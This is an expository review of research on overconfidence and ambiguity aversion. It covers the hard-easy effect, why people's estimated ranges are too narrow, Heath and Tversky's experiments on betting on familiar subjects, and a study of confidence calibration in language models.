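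Even with random sampling, 5 points of overconfidence remained on hard quizzes. By Juslin and colleagues' own estimate of the noise in people's answers, the ends of the scale would create a little under 3 of those points. That leaves about 2 points, which is small enough to be uncertain. Their review left out subjects in which people had extensive professional experience, so its findings apply more to ordinary people taking quizzes than to experts at work.

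### Why hard questions produce overconfidence

The hard-easy effect is the tendency to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. In Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff's classic 1977 study, overconfidence changed to underconfidence at an accuracy of about 75%. That is the midpoint of the two-choice scale, which runs from 50% to 100%, and it is where one would expect the change if random error at the ends of the scale were responsible.

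Luck can create the same pattern. Imagine a class in which every student is 75% confident and would get 75% right in the long run. On a particular quiz, half are lucky and score 80%, while the rest score 70%. A researcher who sorts the students by score will find the low scorers overconfident by 5 points and the high scorers underconfident by 5, although all of them are perfectly calibrated. This happens because the researcher uses each student's score twice, to measure difficulty and to calculate overconfidence. Klayman, Soll and colleagues (1999) avoided this in *Overconfidence* by using half of the questions to measure difficulty and the other half to measure overconfidence.

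Sensible reasoning can have a similar effect on people's estimates of their own scores, as Moore and Healy showed. Suppose a student expects to get m questions right before seeing a quiz, and comes out with an impression of having got y right. Because the impression may be mistaken, the best estimate lies between the two:

estimate = α × m + (1 − α) × y

The weight α is between 0 and 1, and is larger when the impression is less reliable. Suppose m is 5 out of 10 and α is one half. On a hard quiz where the student got 3, an accurate impression leads to an estimate of 4, which is too high. On an easy quiz where the student got 9, it leads to an estimate of 7, which is too low. Both errors occur because the student knows less than the person marking the quiz, not because the student reasoned badly.

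Juslin and colleagues tried to estimate how much of the hard-easy effect would remain after correcting for luck and for the ends of the scale. In 17 of their own data sets, all with randomly sampled questions, overconfidence fell by 6.3 points for every 10-point rise in accuracy. After both corrections it fell by only 2 points, which was not statistically different from zero. But the margin of error included a fall of almost 5 points, and Juslin and colleagues warned that errors could build up when the corrections are combined. Klayman and colleagues provide better evidence that the effect is partly an artefact. In separate experiments, they found that overconfidence varied with the subject of the questions but not with their difficulty.

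Griffin and Tversky's theory about the strength and weight of evidence drew some of its support from hard and easy quizzes, and the results of Juslin and colleagues weaken that support. Juslin and colleagues went too far in saying that their results, if correct, refuted the theory, because the results do not explain the coin problems. In those problems, people's confidence differed between small and large samples that justified the same probability, whereas simple random error would affect both answers alike.

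### Why ranges are worse

Klayman and colleagues found little general overconfidence with two-choice questions but a great deal when people gave ranges. Some ways of asking for a range work better than others, but none in the research Moore and Healy reviewed made people's ranges too wide.

Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2003), in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, noted that people are often fairly realistic when they judge a probability but extremely overconfident when they have to produce a range of values themselves. This is puzzling because the two tasks can require the same information. A person who is 90% sure that a country has between 10 and 30 million people should also be 90% sure when someone else proposes that range and asks how likely it is to be right.

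To explain overconfidence, Juslin and two colleagues proposed in *The naïve intuitive statistician* (2007) that people recall a small sample of similar cases and describe it accurately, but assume that the sample is representative of all such cases. Someone estimating the population of an unfamiliar country might think of a few comparable countries and give a range that covers their populations.

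A simple calculation shows why such ranges would be too narrow. Suppose a person remembers n cases, drawn at random, and gives a range from the smallest to the largest. The unknown case is equally likely to take any position when all n + 1 are put in order, and it falls outside the range only if it comes first or last. The chance that it falls inside is therefore

(n − 1)/(n + 1)

If a person remembers five cases and gives a range from the lowest to the highest, the chance that a new case from the same population falls inside it is 67%, even though the range covers everything the person can think of. To reach 90%, the person would have to remember 19 cases.

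People avoid this problem when they judge a range that someone else proposes. If four of the five countries they remember fall within it, they say 80%. That figure may be too high or too low, but the errors cancel out across many random samples. A range based on the extremes of a small sample tends to be too narrow, because the sample usually misses the extremes of the population.

Lindskog, Winman and Juslin (2013) reported four experiments that support this account. People sometimes guessed a value that, when questioned, they clearly knew to be among the least likely. This makes sense if they rely on a few cases that come to mind rather than on everything they have learned. A model in which short-term memory limits the sample size also fitted the results better than one in which people use their knowledge of the whole distribution. This might help explain why McKenzie and colleagues' experts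 did little better than novices at giving ranges, since someone who knows hundreds of cases may still think of only a handful at a time.

Random error also lowers the hit rate of ranges, but it would have to be very large to explain the whole shortfall. Suppose a person's uncertainty follows a bell curve, and their range would contain the truth 90% of the time if centred correctly, but random error shifts its centre. If these errors are typically as large as the uncertainty itself, the hit rate falls to about 76%, which is still far above the hit rates of McKenzie and colleagues' experts and novices.

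The small-sample account therefore differs from the argument about trick questions. It explains overprecision without appealing to vanity or wishful thinking, but the ranges are still too narrow, and anyone who plans around them will be surprised too often.

### Language models as judges

Psychologists have also attributed overconfidence to motives, such as the wish to think well of oneself. Language models provide a partial test of this explanation, since there is little reason to think they are protecting their self-esteem. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models six sets of questions and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The models' confidence averaged 88%, and 79% of their answers were correct.

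That 9-point gap depends heavily on which questions are asked, as it does with people. The models were mostly underconfident on science questions and reading comprehension, where they did very well. They were overconfident when they judged answers the researchers supplied, half of them deliberately false. On logic puzzles from a law school admission test, GPT-4o was 86% confident and 36% correct, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was 98% confident and 97% correct.

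One set of questions avoids several problems with ordinary quizzes. For example, a model might have to guess the age at death of an American man who has lived to at least 25, then state the probability that its guess is within 5 years of the truth. Other questions used margins of 1, 10 or 20 years. Official life tables give the actual probability of success for any guess, so the measure of difficulty does not depend on how well the model happened to score. No quiz writer has picked out misleading cases, either.

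The hard-easy effect was still strong. With a margin of 1 year, the models were 34% confident on average, but their guesses had only a 10% chance of being right. With a margin of 20 years, they were 81% confident and the actual chance was 92%. Their confidence fell as the task got harder, but not by nearly enough. Errors that vary from one attempt to the next probably don't explain this, because all but one of the models ran on a setting meant to give the same output each time.

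On the life-expectancy task, the five models sold as reasoning models were 54% confident on average, and their guesses had a 54% chance of being right. The other six were 67% confident on average, but their guesses had a 53% chance of being right. The worst of them, Claude Haiku 3, hardly adjusted its confidence to the difficulty of the question.

Some of the better results may reflect memorised figures from the life tables. Michael and colleagues found strong signs that a model was using specific figures from the tables in 22% of all answers, and in more than 70% of those from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Overconfidence and the hard-easy effect remained among answers without any such signs.

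These results show that a judge with no pride of its own can produce the hard-easy effect by adjusting its confidence too little. They do not rule out human motives as a source of overconfidence, because models learn from human text and may copy how people express confidence. The six models without the reasoning label gave a multiple of 5% in 91% of their answers, much as people favour round numbers. Developers also train models on human ratings, which may reward an assured tone. All eleven models date from 2024 or 2025 and newer ones have superseded them, so the study is better evidence of how overconfidence can arise than of how well current models are calibrated.

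### The overconfidence that remains

Klayman and colleagues designed their three experiments to separate real biases from the statistical effects that any imperfect judge would show, and they still found an overall tendency towards overconfidence. They also found that some people were consistently more overconfident than others, which random error would not produce.

Trick questions cannot explain the overconfidence of Keren's amateur bridge players either, because the bidding set the contracts, and no researcher picked them to be surprising.

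Other experiments link overconfidence to the way people think about a question. Sieck and co-authors (2007) found that people were less overconfident when they assessed each possible answer independently. Assessing answers this way should have made little difference if overconfidence came only from random error in turning a feeling into a number. Walters, Fernbach, Fox and Sloman (2015) argued in *Known Unknowns* that people often neglect the evidence they don't have. They asked people to list their thoughts while answering trivia questions, and those who thought more about what they did not know were less overconfident.

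The argument about question selection also applies to experts' everyday work. A clue that is right in 91% of ordinary cases supports 91% confidence only if the cases are ordinary. Specialists often see patients because the usual signs have misled another doctor, and intelligence analysts study opponents who are trying to deceive them. Misleading cases are a normal part of such work, so an expert whose confidence suits typical cases will be overconfident about the cases they see.

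## Heath and Tversky's betting experiments

Heath and Tversky ran five experiments to find out whether people like betting on subjects they know. In most, participants estimated how likely their answers or predictions were to be right, then chose between betting on them and entering a lottery with that chance of winning. Participants who felt knowledgeable tended to prefer betting on their own judgement. They were also overconfident, so they would usually have won more often with the lottery.

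The competence hypothesis is that when people consider two bets equally likely to win, they prefer the one on a subject they feel they understand. This feeling of competence depends on how much people know compared with how much there is to know. Experience therefore strengthens it, and being reminded of information they lack weakens it, especially if other people have that information.

Earlier research had given some reason to doubt that people always dislike vague probabilities. In a 1971 experiment by William Howell, players won if they hit a target with a dart and a roulette wheel they spun landed on a marked section. A player who hit the target 75% of the time and faced a 40% chance on the wheel would win 30% of the time. Howell varied the difficulty of the two parts while keeping the overall chance the same. The players knew the odds on the wheel but not their own accuracy, so anyone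 who disliked vagueness should have preferred an easy throw and a difficult spin. Instead, 87% of their choices favoured relying on skill.

### Credit and blame

Heath and Tversky offer two explanations for the preference. People may have learned that they usually do better in familiar situations, and may expect to do so even when their chances are no better. Heath and Tversky favour the second explanation, that a bet brings credit or blame as well as money. Football fans can attribute a correct prediction to their knowledge and blame a wrong one on an upset. Someone who knows nothing about football gets little credit for a correct guess, and a wrong one exposes their ignorance. In a lottery, everyone attributes both winning and losing to luck.

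Heath and Tversky gave no formula for this, but a simple one captures the idea. Suppose a bet pays a prize x with probability p, the credit for being right is worth c, and the blame for being wrong costs b:

value of the bet = p(x + c) − (1 − p)b

A lottery with the same prize and probability is worth px, so the person prefers their own bet when pc is greater than (1 − p)b, or equivalently when p is above b/(b + c). If credit is worth $3 to a football fan and blame costs $1, the fan prefers to bet on their own prediction when they think it has more than a 25% chance of being right. If credit is worth $1 and blame costs $3, the threshold is 75%. People who feel ignorant should therefore usually prefer the lottery, except when they are very sure of their answer.

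The explanation is meant for educated guesses. Heath and Tversky accept that when experts are supposed to know all the facts, a mistake probably embarrasses them more than it would a novice.

The competence hypothesis implies that people avoid the unknown box in Ellsberg's two-box problem because it makes them feel ignorant. Somebody could know the proportion of red balls in it, but they do not. A person who bets on red may also be wrong in a sense before drawing, if most of the balls are green. With the 50/50 box, only the draw can prove them wrong.

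Curley, Yates and Abrams (1986), in *Psychological Sources of Ambiguity Avoidance*, provide some support for the role of blame. They tested six explanations of why people avoid ambiguous lotteries and found that only the expectation that others would evaluate the decision affected people's choices. People avoided the box with unknown contents more when they expected others to see what was in it.

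The same reasoning might explain why people would rather guess about the future than the past. Heath and Tversky offered 184 people a choice between guessing whether a randomly chosen stock would rise or fall the next day and guessing whether it had risen or fallen the day before, with $5 for a correct guess. Of these, 67% preferred to guess about the next day. Both guesses are equally vague, so a dislike of vagueness does not explain the choice. The guesses differ in that other people already know the previous day's price.

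None of the five main experiments measured credit or blame. Heath and Tversky also seem to have settled on credit and blame as the explanation after collecting the data. Tversky's 1990 report to the US Air Force includes an earlier draft with the same five experiments, in which they suggest instead that people enjoy a challenge or like to demonstrate their competence. The experiments are therefore much better evidence that the preference exists than of what causes it.

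### Betting on quiz answers

In the first experiment, 55 students answered 30 four-choice general-knowledge questions on subjects such as history, geography and sport. They stated how likely each answer was to be right, from 25% for a pure guess to 100% for certainty. Heath and Tversky explained calibration and warned them that both overconfidence and underconfidence would reduce their earnings.

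The students then chose between two bets. One, the judgement bet, paid if their answer was right. The other, a matched lottery, had a chance of winning equal to the probability they had stated, so a student who had said 75% would win by drawing a chip numbered 1 to 75 from a bag of 100. Twenty-six students played for cash, with ten randomly chosen bets worth $1.50 each, and the other 29 received course credit.

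Heath and Tversky compared five hypotheses about how often people would choose the judgement bet.

| Hypothesis | Predicted share choosing the judgement bet |
| --- | --- |
| Expected utility: only the prize and its probability matter | 50% at every level of confidence |
| Ambiguity aversion: people dislike vague probabilities | Below 50% at every level |
| Chance aversion: people dislike lotteries | Above 50% at every level |
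| Regression: people treat vague probabilities as less extreme than stated | High at low confidence, falling as confidence rises |
| Competence: people like betting on what they know | Low at low confidence, rising as confidence rises |

The competence hypothesis predicts a rise because people generally know more about the questions they feel sure of. The exception is at 100%, where the lottery is certain to pay. The results fitted this prediction best.

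| Judged probability | Share choosing the judgement bet, paid students | Share choosing the judgement bet, unpaid students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% to 50% | 29% | 22% |
| Between 50% and 75% | 42% | 43% |
| 75% to 100% | 55% | 69% |

Students tended to choose the lottery when they were less than 65% sure and their own answer when they were surer than that. Most of them (72%) bet on their own answers more readily when their confidence was above the median. But the students chose the lottery in about 62% of all the choices in the table, because they were unsure of most of their answers. Those playing for money bet on their confident answers only 55% of the time, although this figure includes answers given at 100%, where choosing the lottery makes obvious sense.

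Heath and Tversky then repeated the experiment with lotteries whose chance of winning was six percentage points above or below the stated probability. When people were at least 75% sure of an answer, 70% of their responses still favoured the judgement bet over a lottery with the higher chance. When they were at most 50% sure, 52% of responses favoured a lottery with the lower chance. People who made these choices accepted a lower chance of winning by their own estimates. With exactly matched lotteries, a participant who had no real preference could pick either bet without apparently reducing their chance of winning.

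Both groups of students were overconfident in the original experiment. The paid students were 60% confident on average and got 47% of the answers right, while the unpaid students were 53% confident and got 43% right. They were fairly well calibrated at low probabilities but much too confident at high ones, where they most often turned down the lottery.

For half of the questions, Heath and Tversky offered a bet against the student's answer. A student who was 65% sure of answer A could either bet that the right answer was B, C or D, or enter a lottery with a 35% chance of winning. Students chose to bet against their answer only 40.5% of the time, and this rate did not vary systematically with their confidence. Heath and Tversky suggest that people like to bet on their beliefs and dislike betting against them, but acknowledge that people may prefer a bet on one answer to a bet on any of three.

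### Separating knowledge from probability

In the quiz, people felt surest of the answers they felt they knew most about. Goodie and Young (2007), in *The skill element in decision making under uncertainty*, point out that this is especially likely when the questions cover several subjects, because more of the low-confidence questions then come from subjects people know little about. So the students might have been responding to the probability alone, for example by trusting their own answer whenever it seemed likely to be right.

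In their second experiment, Heath and Tversky asked people to rate their knowledge of each item as well as state a probability. Twenty students predicted the winners of 14 football games a week for five weeks. In August 1988, 100 volunteers at the Republican National Convention estimated the chances that George Bush would carry each of 13 states in the presidential election. As in the quiz, people chose the judgement bet more often as their stated probability rose. They also chose it more often when they rated their knowledge highly. This held at every probability level above 50% for football and at every level for the election. For their home state, 70% of the convention volunteers chose the judgement bet over the lottery.

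The number of students in the football experiment is uncertain. Heath and Tversky report a statistical test with 77 degrees of freedom, which would normally mean 78 participants rather than 20, and the 1990 draft has the same mismatch. They may have treated each student's week of predictions as a separate case, which would give up to 100 cases, or the figure of 20 may be a mistake. The main result would probably hold either way. They report an average correlation of 0.33 between choosing the judgement bet and stating a high probability, with a test statistic of 8.7. With only 20 students who varied as much as the reported figures imply, the statistic would be about 4.4, which is still very unlikely to arise by chance.

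Participants would have won 64% of football bets and 78% of election bets on their own predictions, compared with 73% and 80% on the matched lotteries. A matched lottery wins, on average, as often as people say they will be right, so the differences of 9 and 2 points measure the participants' overconfidence. The election figure is much less informative than one might expect from 100 participants, because they all predicted the same 13 states and a national swing would have affected those states together.

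The third experiment tested whether people like betting on their knowledge even when they expect to be wrong. Heath and Tversky asked 108 students open-ended questions about 12 future events, such as which film would win the Oscar for best picture. These questions had so many possible answers that even a well-informed student could easily give their best guess only a 30% chance of being right. The students rated their knowledge of each subject as high or low, then chose between betting on their own prediction and betting on a matched lottery.

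| | Judged probability below 50% | Judged probability 50% or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low rated knowledge | 36% chose the judgement bet | 58% chose the judgement bet |
| High rated knowledge | 61% chose the judgement bet | 69% chose the judgement bet |

Students who felt knowledgeable preferred their own prediction even when they thought it would probably be wrong, so a simple rule of backing likely answers cannot explain the results. Feeling knowledgeable made a 25-point difference for unlikely predictions and an 11-point difference for likely ones.

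Among students who felt ignorant but gave their prediction at least a 50% chance, 58% also preferred to bet on their own judgement. Under a strict version of the competence hypothesis, they should have preferred the lottery. The formula for credit and blame allows for this exception, because even people who expect more blame than credit should bet on their own judgement when they are sure enough of it. However, the 58% comes from only 128 responses and could be partly due to chance.

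### Strong and weak subjects

In their fourth experiment, Heath and Tversky compared each participant across two topics, politics and football. They asked 110 psychology students to rate their knowledge of both on a nine-point scale, and invited the 25 who rated one above the midpoint and the other below it. Twenty-three took part, 12 who rated themselves higher in politics and 11 who rated themselves higher in football.

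Each student predicted the results of 20 football games and of 20 state contests in the 1988 presidential election, and stated a probability for each prediction. Heath and Tversky paid them according to the Brier score, which rewards people for stating the probability they believe. In a second session, the students ranked sets of three bets: one on a prediction in their strong subject, one on a prediction in their weak subject, and a lottery. The three bets in each set were equally likely to win by the student's own estimates. To encourage careful ranking, Heath and Tversky promised to play out four fifths of the bets the students ranked first and one fifth of those they ranked second.

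| Bet | Ranked first | Ranked second | Ranked third | Average rank | Winning rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong subject | 192 | 85 | 68 | 1.64 | 60% |
| Lottery | 74 | 155 | 116 | 2.12 | 69% |
| Weak subject | 79 | 105 | 161 | 2.23 | 64% |

The students clearly preferred to bet on their strong subject. They did so at every level of probability except 100%, and their stated probability made little difference to how they ranked the bets. Ambiguity aversion cannot explain this preference, because the lottery was the only bet with a precise probability.

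There is much less evidence that the students avoided their weak subject. Its average rank was only slightly worse than the lottery's. The students ranked it first slightly more often than the lottery, 79 times against 74, but they also ranked it last much more often, so some may have disliked it strongly while others didn't mind it.

The bets the students liked best were the least likely to win. The lottery's 69% chance of winning matched the average probability the students had stated, so they were overconfident by 9 points in their strong subject and 5 points in their weak one. Because the bets in each set had the same stated probability, the comparison shows only that a given level of confidence was less justified in the strong subject, not that football followers were worse at predicting football than politics.

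The design benefits from having about half of the students stronger in each subject. An unusual run of football results would therefore have lowered the winning rate in the strong subject for some students and in the weak subject for others. But all the students predicted the same 40 events, and Heath and Tversky report no test of whether the difference in overconfidence could be due to chance. The table also contains 345 sets of bets, or 15 per student, although they say each student ranked 20.

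The "experts" in this experiment were students who said they knew more about one topic than the other. The experiment did not test their knowledge or give them professional experience, and Goodie and Young note that the evidence comes from only two topics and an unusual selection method. About three quarters of the original group did not report the required difference in knowledge between the two topics, and the preference may be weaker in people like them. Klein, Cerully and colleagues (2010), in *Ability, chance, and ambiguity aversion*, add that past studies of this kind relied on how competent people already felt and did not try to change that feeling. Later researchers did vary feelings of competence, and some proposed that people are really seeking control.

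Heath and Tversky found a similar result when people estimated quantities. They asked 93 people to give ranges they were 80% sure contained the true value, for quantities such as the driving distance from San Francisco to Los Angeles. Most people preferred betting on their range to a lottery with an 80% chance of winning, but the ranges contained the true value only 69% of the time. Overprecision and a liking for their own judgement both pushed people towards the worse bet.

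### Prices for familiar and unfamiliar bets

The first four experiments depend on stated probabilities, so a systematic error in those probabilities could distort the comparison between bets. Heath and Tversky avoided asking for probabilities in the fifth experiment. Sixty-eight students stated how much cash they considered equivalent to each of 12 bets that paid $15 if a statement was true. Some statements were about familiar matters, such as the distance from New York to San Francisco, and others were about less familiar ones, such as the distance from Beijing to Bangkok.

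Different students priced opposite sides of the same question. One student might price a bet that New York and San Francisco are more than 2,500 miles apart, and another a bet that they are less. One side must win, so the two bets together are worth $15, and someone who cares only about expected winnings should value them at $7.50 each on average. This holds however likely each side is, because the more likely one bet seems to win, the less likely its opposite seems.

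The students priced familiar bets at $7.12 on average and unfamiliar ones at $5.96. The familiar bets had the higher average in 11 of the 12 pairs of questions. Heath and Tversky describe the difference as a premium of nearly 20% for betting on something familiar. But the students valued a coin toss for the same $15 at $7.00 on average, almost as much as a familiar bet, so the premium seems to come mainly from a reluctance to bet on the unfamiliar. In the fourth experiment, by contrast, the liking for the strong subject was much clearer than the dislike of the weak one.

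Familiar questions might also have produced more extreme probabilities, which could themselves affect prices. In the 1990 draft, Heath and Tversky checked this by dropping four pairs of questions in which the average prices for the two sides differed by $3 or more. Familiar bets still had higher prices, at $7.17 compared with $5.78 for unfamiliar ones.

Heath and Tversky also tested whether any consistent set of probabilities could explain the prices. If a familiar statement H is more likely than an unfamiliar statement L, then not-H must be less likely than not-L, because the probabilities of a statement and its opposite add up to 1. Someone who cares only about the chance of winning therefore cannot value a bet on H above a bet on L and also value a bet on not-H above a bet on not-L.

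The students' prices sometimes broke this rule. The median price was $7.50 for a bet that more than 85% of Stanford undergraduates lived in campus housing, and $10 for the opposite bet. For a similar question about the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, the medians were $3 and $7. These Stanford students therefore put higher prices on both bets about their own university than on the matching bets about the other one. The two Stanford prices add up to $17.50, although the two bets together could pay only $15.

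Median prices broke the rule in favour of the familiar subject in five of the 12 pairs of questions, and in favour of the unfamiliar subject in none. A finer test, which compared individual prices, favoured the familiar subject in 10 pairs and the unfamiliar subject in one, with one tie.

### Could a bias in judgement explain the choices?

Heath and Tversky conclude that people's preferences differ from their beliefs. A sceptic could reply that the bets reflected what people really believed, and that the probabilities they stated were too low for subjects they knew and too high for subjects they didn't. That would explain the bets, because a person who says 70% but really believes 80% should prefer to bet on their own prediction than on a 70% lottery.

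Heath and Tversky's first argument against this is that people would then have been less overconfident in their strong subject, but they were more overconfident. This rules out bets based on accurate beliefs, but not bets based on private beliefs that were even more overconfident than the stated ones. For example, a student who privately believes an answer is 80% likely to be right, states 70% and is right 60% of the time has understated their belief, but the stated probability is still 10 points too high.

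They also argue that the Brier score gave people a reason to state their beliefs accurately, because it made each stated probability a kind of bet. But the incentive was weak for small errors. Someone who believes 75% but says 70% worsens their expected Brier score by only 0.05², or 0.0025, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the students might not have noticed or cared. The argument also applies only to the fourth experiment, because the others did not pay people according to this score.

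Their last argument is that the students in the fifth experiment never stated a probability, so a bias in stating probabilities could not have affected their prices. This is true, but people still need some sense of how likely a bet is to win before they can price it, and this sense may not obey the rules of probability. Windschitl (2000), in *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity*, argues that people's numerical estimates for two opposite possibilities can add up to 1 even when their feelings of certainty are not complementary. Macchi, Osherson and Krantz, in *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, found conditions in which even the numerical estimates added up to less than 1.

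Heath and Tversky go too far in saying that their results cannot come from a bias in judgement. Suppose a student knows so little about Asian geography that neither "more than 3,000 miles" nor "less than 3,000 miles" seems likely on its own. The student would offer a low price for either bet because it seemed unlikely, even with no particular dislike of betting on unfamiliar subjects. Each student in the fifth experiment saw only one side of a question, so nothing prompted them to notice that one of the two had to be true.

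The bets against one's own answer in the first experiment provide another test of the sceptic's explanation, though Heath and Tversky did not use them this way. If people believed their confident answers were even more likely to be right than they said, they should have been especially reluctant to bet against those answers. Yet their willingness to do so was unrelated to their confidence. This counts against the sceptic's explanation, unless some other tendency cancelled the effect.

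No simple bias in stated probabilities explains all of these results. A preference for betting on familiar subjects explains most of them more easily. Hidden beliefs may still account for part of the effect, particularly in the prices in the fifth experiment.

### Changes of belief in studies of ambiguity

Heath and Tversky made a similar criticism of studies that had suggested people prefer ambiguity when the chance of winning is small or the chance of losing is large. Researchers typically gave people a probability and varied how reliable it was supposed to be. Heath and Tversky suspected that this also changed how likely people thought the event was.

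Heath and Tversky asked 126 people to imagine working for an insurance company and estimating a 1% chance that a product was defective. Half read that they felt confident about the estimate, and the others that they felt considerable uncertainty about it. Asked how more information would change the estimate, 45% of the confident group and 75% of the uncertain group expected it to rise. When the estimate was 90%, the share expecting it to fall was 29% in the confident group and 58% in the uncertain group. Results were similar when the estimate came from independent observers.

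This is a reasonable response to an unreliable estimate. An estimate of 1% cannot be more than one point too high, but it can be far too low. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the estimate is wrong and the true figure is 10%, the overall chance of a defect is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10%, or 1.9%. An insurer who charges more for the uncertain risk may simply expect to pay more claims. (The same arithmetic matters to forecasters whose model may be wrong.)

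In unpublished work, Parayre and Daniel Kahneman found the same problem with coloured balls. When people compared a box containing 5% red balls with one containing anywhere from 0% to 10%, 47% thought red was more likely from the vague box and 28% from the clear one. In a similar choice with slightly higher probabilities, 74% preferred the vague box for a chance to win $100, and 12% preferred the clear one. People's beliefs about the odds could therefore explain some of their apparent taste for ambiguity, but perhaps not all of it, because the choices were more lopsided than the judgements.

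Ellsberg's original boxes avoid this difficulty. Nobody has a reason to think that either red or green is more common in the unknown box, so its vagueness should not raise or lower the probability of either color.

Heath and Tversky conclude that it is "exceedingly difficult—if not impossible" to infer people's beliefs from their bets. They suggest that a preference for familiar subjects might also explain why many managers do not regard calculated risks in their own field as gambles, and why some investors concentrate on a few companies they presumably know. They did not test either suggestion.

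### How overconfidence and preference combine

Heath and Tversky say that students in the fourth experiment lost 15% of their expected earnings by betting on their strong subject. The lottery won 69% of the time and the strong subject 60%, and the difference of 9 points is 15% of 60, but 13% of the 69 that the lottery would have paid. Both percentages are for a student who always bet on the strong subject, but the students ranked it first in only 56% of the sets. If each kind of bet won at its average rate, their first choices would have won about 63% of the time, a loss of about 9% compared with always choosing the lottery.

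Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli (2019), in *Belief elicitation when more than money matters*, point out that nobody can tell how much of such a loss came from overconfidence and how much people knowingly accepted for reasons other than money. The design provides one clue, because students who believed their stated probabilities would have thought all three bets equally likely to win, and so would not have expected their choice to cost them anything. Overconfidence made the strong subject a worse bet than the lottery, and their liking for that subject made them choose it more often.

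Suppose an analyst's predictions are right 60% of the time, and a correct one pays $100. For each prediction, the analyst can instead take a lottery for the same prize, with a chance of winning that is equally likely to be anything from 50% to 100%. To maximise winnings, the analyst should take every lottery with more than a 60% chance.

An overconfident analyst who gives the predictions a 69% chance of being right, as the students did in their strong subject, will turn down lotteries with a 60% to 69% chance of winning. An accurate analyst who will give up six percentage points to bet on their own predictions, as many participants did in the modified quiz, will turn down lotteries between 60% and 66%. An analyst with both tendencies will turn down every lottery up to 75%.

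Let d be the number of points above 60% at which the analyst starts to accept the lottery. The analyst makes a costly choice in d out of every 50 cases, and loses d/2 dollars on average each time, so the average loss per offer is

(d/50) × (d/2) = d²/100 dollars

| | Accepts lotteries above | Largest expected loss on one offer | Average loss per offer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither tendency | 60% | $0 | $0 |
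| Overconfidence only | 69% | $9 | $0.81 |
| Liking for own bets only | 66% | $6 | $0.36 |
| Both | 75% | $15 | $2.25 |

For an analyst with both tendencies, the largest loss is the sum of the largest losses from each tendency alone, but the average loss is almost twice the sum of the two separate averages. An analyst with both tendencies turns down more good lotteries, and the additional ones are the most valuable.

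Correcting the analyst's probabilities would reduce the average loss from $2.25 to $0.36. The analyst might accept the remaining $0.36 loss for the satisfaction of backing their own judgement. But without the correction, the analyst would think they were giving up at most $6 on any one offer, when they could be giving up as much as $15.

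## Later tests of why people bet on what they feel they know

Heath and Tversky's experiments left open why people like betting on subjects they feel they know. Later researchers tested several explanations, using experiments that share only some features with the originals. None of them seems to have published a direct replication of the five experiments that was preregistered, meaning that the methods and analysis were fixed before any data were collected.

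One of the closest tests is Keppe and Weber's *Judged Knowledge and Ambiguity Aversion* (1992). Like Heath and Tversky's pricing experiment, it compared bets on opposite sides of the same question. The combined cash value of the two bets depended on how much people thought they knew about the subject. Heath and Tversky's students each saw only one side, but Keppe and Weber's participants could bet both on an event and against it, so they were better placed to notice that one of the bets had to pay.

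### Comparing one bet with another

Craig Fox and Amos Tversky proposed the comparative ignorance hypothesis in 1995, which holds that people avoid vague bets mainly when something reminds them of what they don't know. In their account, someone who considers a vague bet by itself judges it by how likely it is to win. If the person can also choose a better-understood bet, or thinks of people who know more, the contrast makes the vague bet less attractive.

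They tested it on 141 Stanford undergraduates with a version of Ellsberg's two boxes that used bags of red and black poker chips. The students stated the most they would pay for a ticket that paid $100 if they won. Some priced a ticket for only one bag, and others priced tickets for both. *Comparative Ignorance and the Ellsberg Phenomenon* (Arlo-Costa and Helzner, 2005) gives the average prices.

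| | 50/50 bag | Unknown bag | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students who priced one bag | $17.94 | $18.42 | −$0.48 |
| Students who priced both bags | $24.34 | $14.85 | $9.49 |

Students who saw only one bag said they would pay about the same for a ticket, whichever bag it was. Seeing both raised the price they would pay for the 50/50 bag by $6.40 and lowered it for the unknown bag by $3.57, so more of the gap came from a greater liking for the 50/50 bet than from a dislike of the unknown one. These tickets were hypothetical, but a second study with real money gave similar results.

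If comparison matters this much, Heath and Tversky probably measured the preference for familiar subjects under conditions that strengthen it. In four of their five experiments, people chose between bets placed side by side. An expert deciding whether to act on a single forecast, with no alternative to compare it with, may feel the preference less.

Other researchers have had mixed success in repeating Fox and Tversky's result. Chow and Sarin (2001), in *Comparative Ignorance and the Ellsberg Paradox*, found that people paid less for vague bets than for clear ones even when they priced each kind alone, though the difference was larger when they priced both together. A market experiment, *Ambiguity in Individual Choice and Market Environments*, also reports support for Fox and Tversky's hypothesis.

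Dolan and Jones (2002), in *Explaining attitudes towards ambiguity*, did not find support for an effect of comparison. Their 93 participants valued bets on drawing a blue ball from a bag of 100, with a £10 prize and one bet played for real. Some saw a clear bet and a vague one together, and others saw only one kind. The study also tested whether comparison matters equally at all probabilities, including those close to 0 and 1, which earlier studies had not covered. However, 93 people divided among several groups is a small sample for detecting whether comparison changes the difference between the prices people give clear and vague bets.

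Arlo-Costa and Helzner's own results are the hardest to reconcile with the hypothesis. They asked 97 students at Carnegie Mellon University to price a ticket that paid $55 if a black chip came out of the bag. On the first question, when each student had seen only one bag, two groups offered averages of $15.33 and $13.65 for the 50/50 bag, while two others offered $5.42 and $6.40 for the unknown bag. This gap was very large, although it had nearly vanished at Stanford.

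I would not put much weight on the size of that gap. Everyone in a class received the same questionnaire, so differences between classes could have contributed. More importantly, these students could win only on black, whereas Fox and Tversky let theirs choose a colour. Anyone who suspected the experimenters of filling the unknown bag with white chips had good reason to offer less for it. If the students paid in proportion to their chance of winning, their prices imply that they gave black a chance of about 18% to 23%, which would reflect pessimism about the bag rather than a dislike of vagueness.

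Researchers also cannot be sure who is making a comparison. Fox and Tversky accepted that people who see only the unknown bag may think of a 50/50 bag themselves, especially if they have met the problem before. This is plausible, but it lets defenders of the hypothesis explain away any gap that appears when people judge each bet by itself. Fox and Weber (2002) made the hypothesis easier to test by predicting the effect of order. They argued that people judge the first bet in a questionnaire by itself and later bets against it, so preferences between subjects should be stronger for the later bets. If they are right, the large gap on Arlo-Costa and Helzner's first question counts against the hypothesis, apart from the problem with the colours.

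Taken together, the studies support the claim that comparison increases ambiguity aversion better than the claim that aversion disappears without it.

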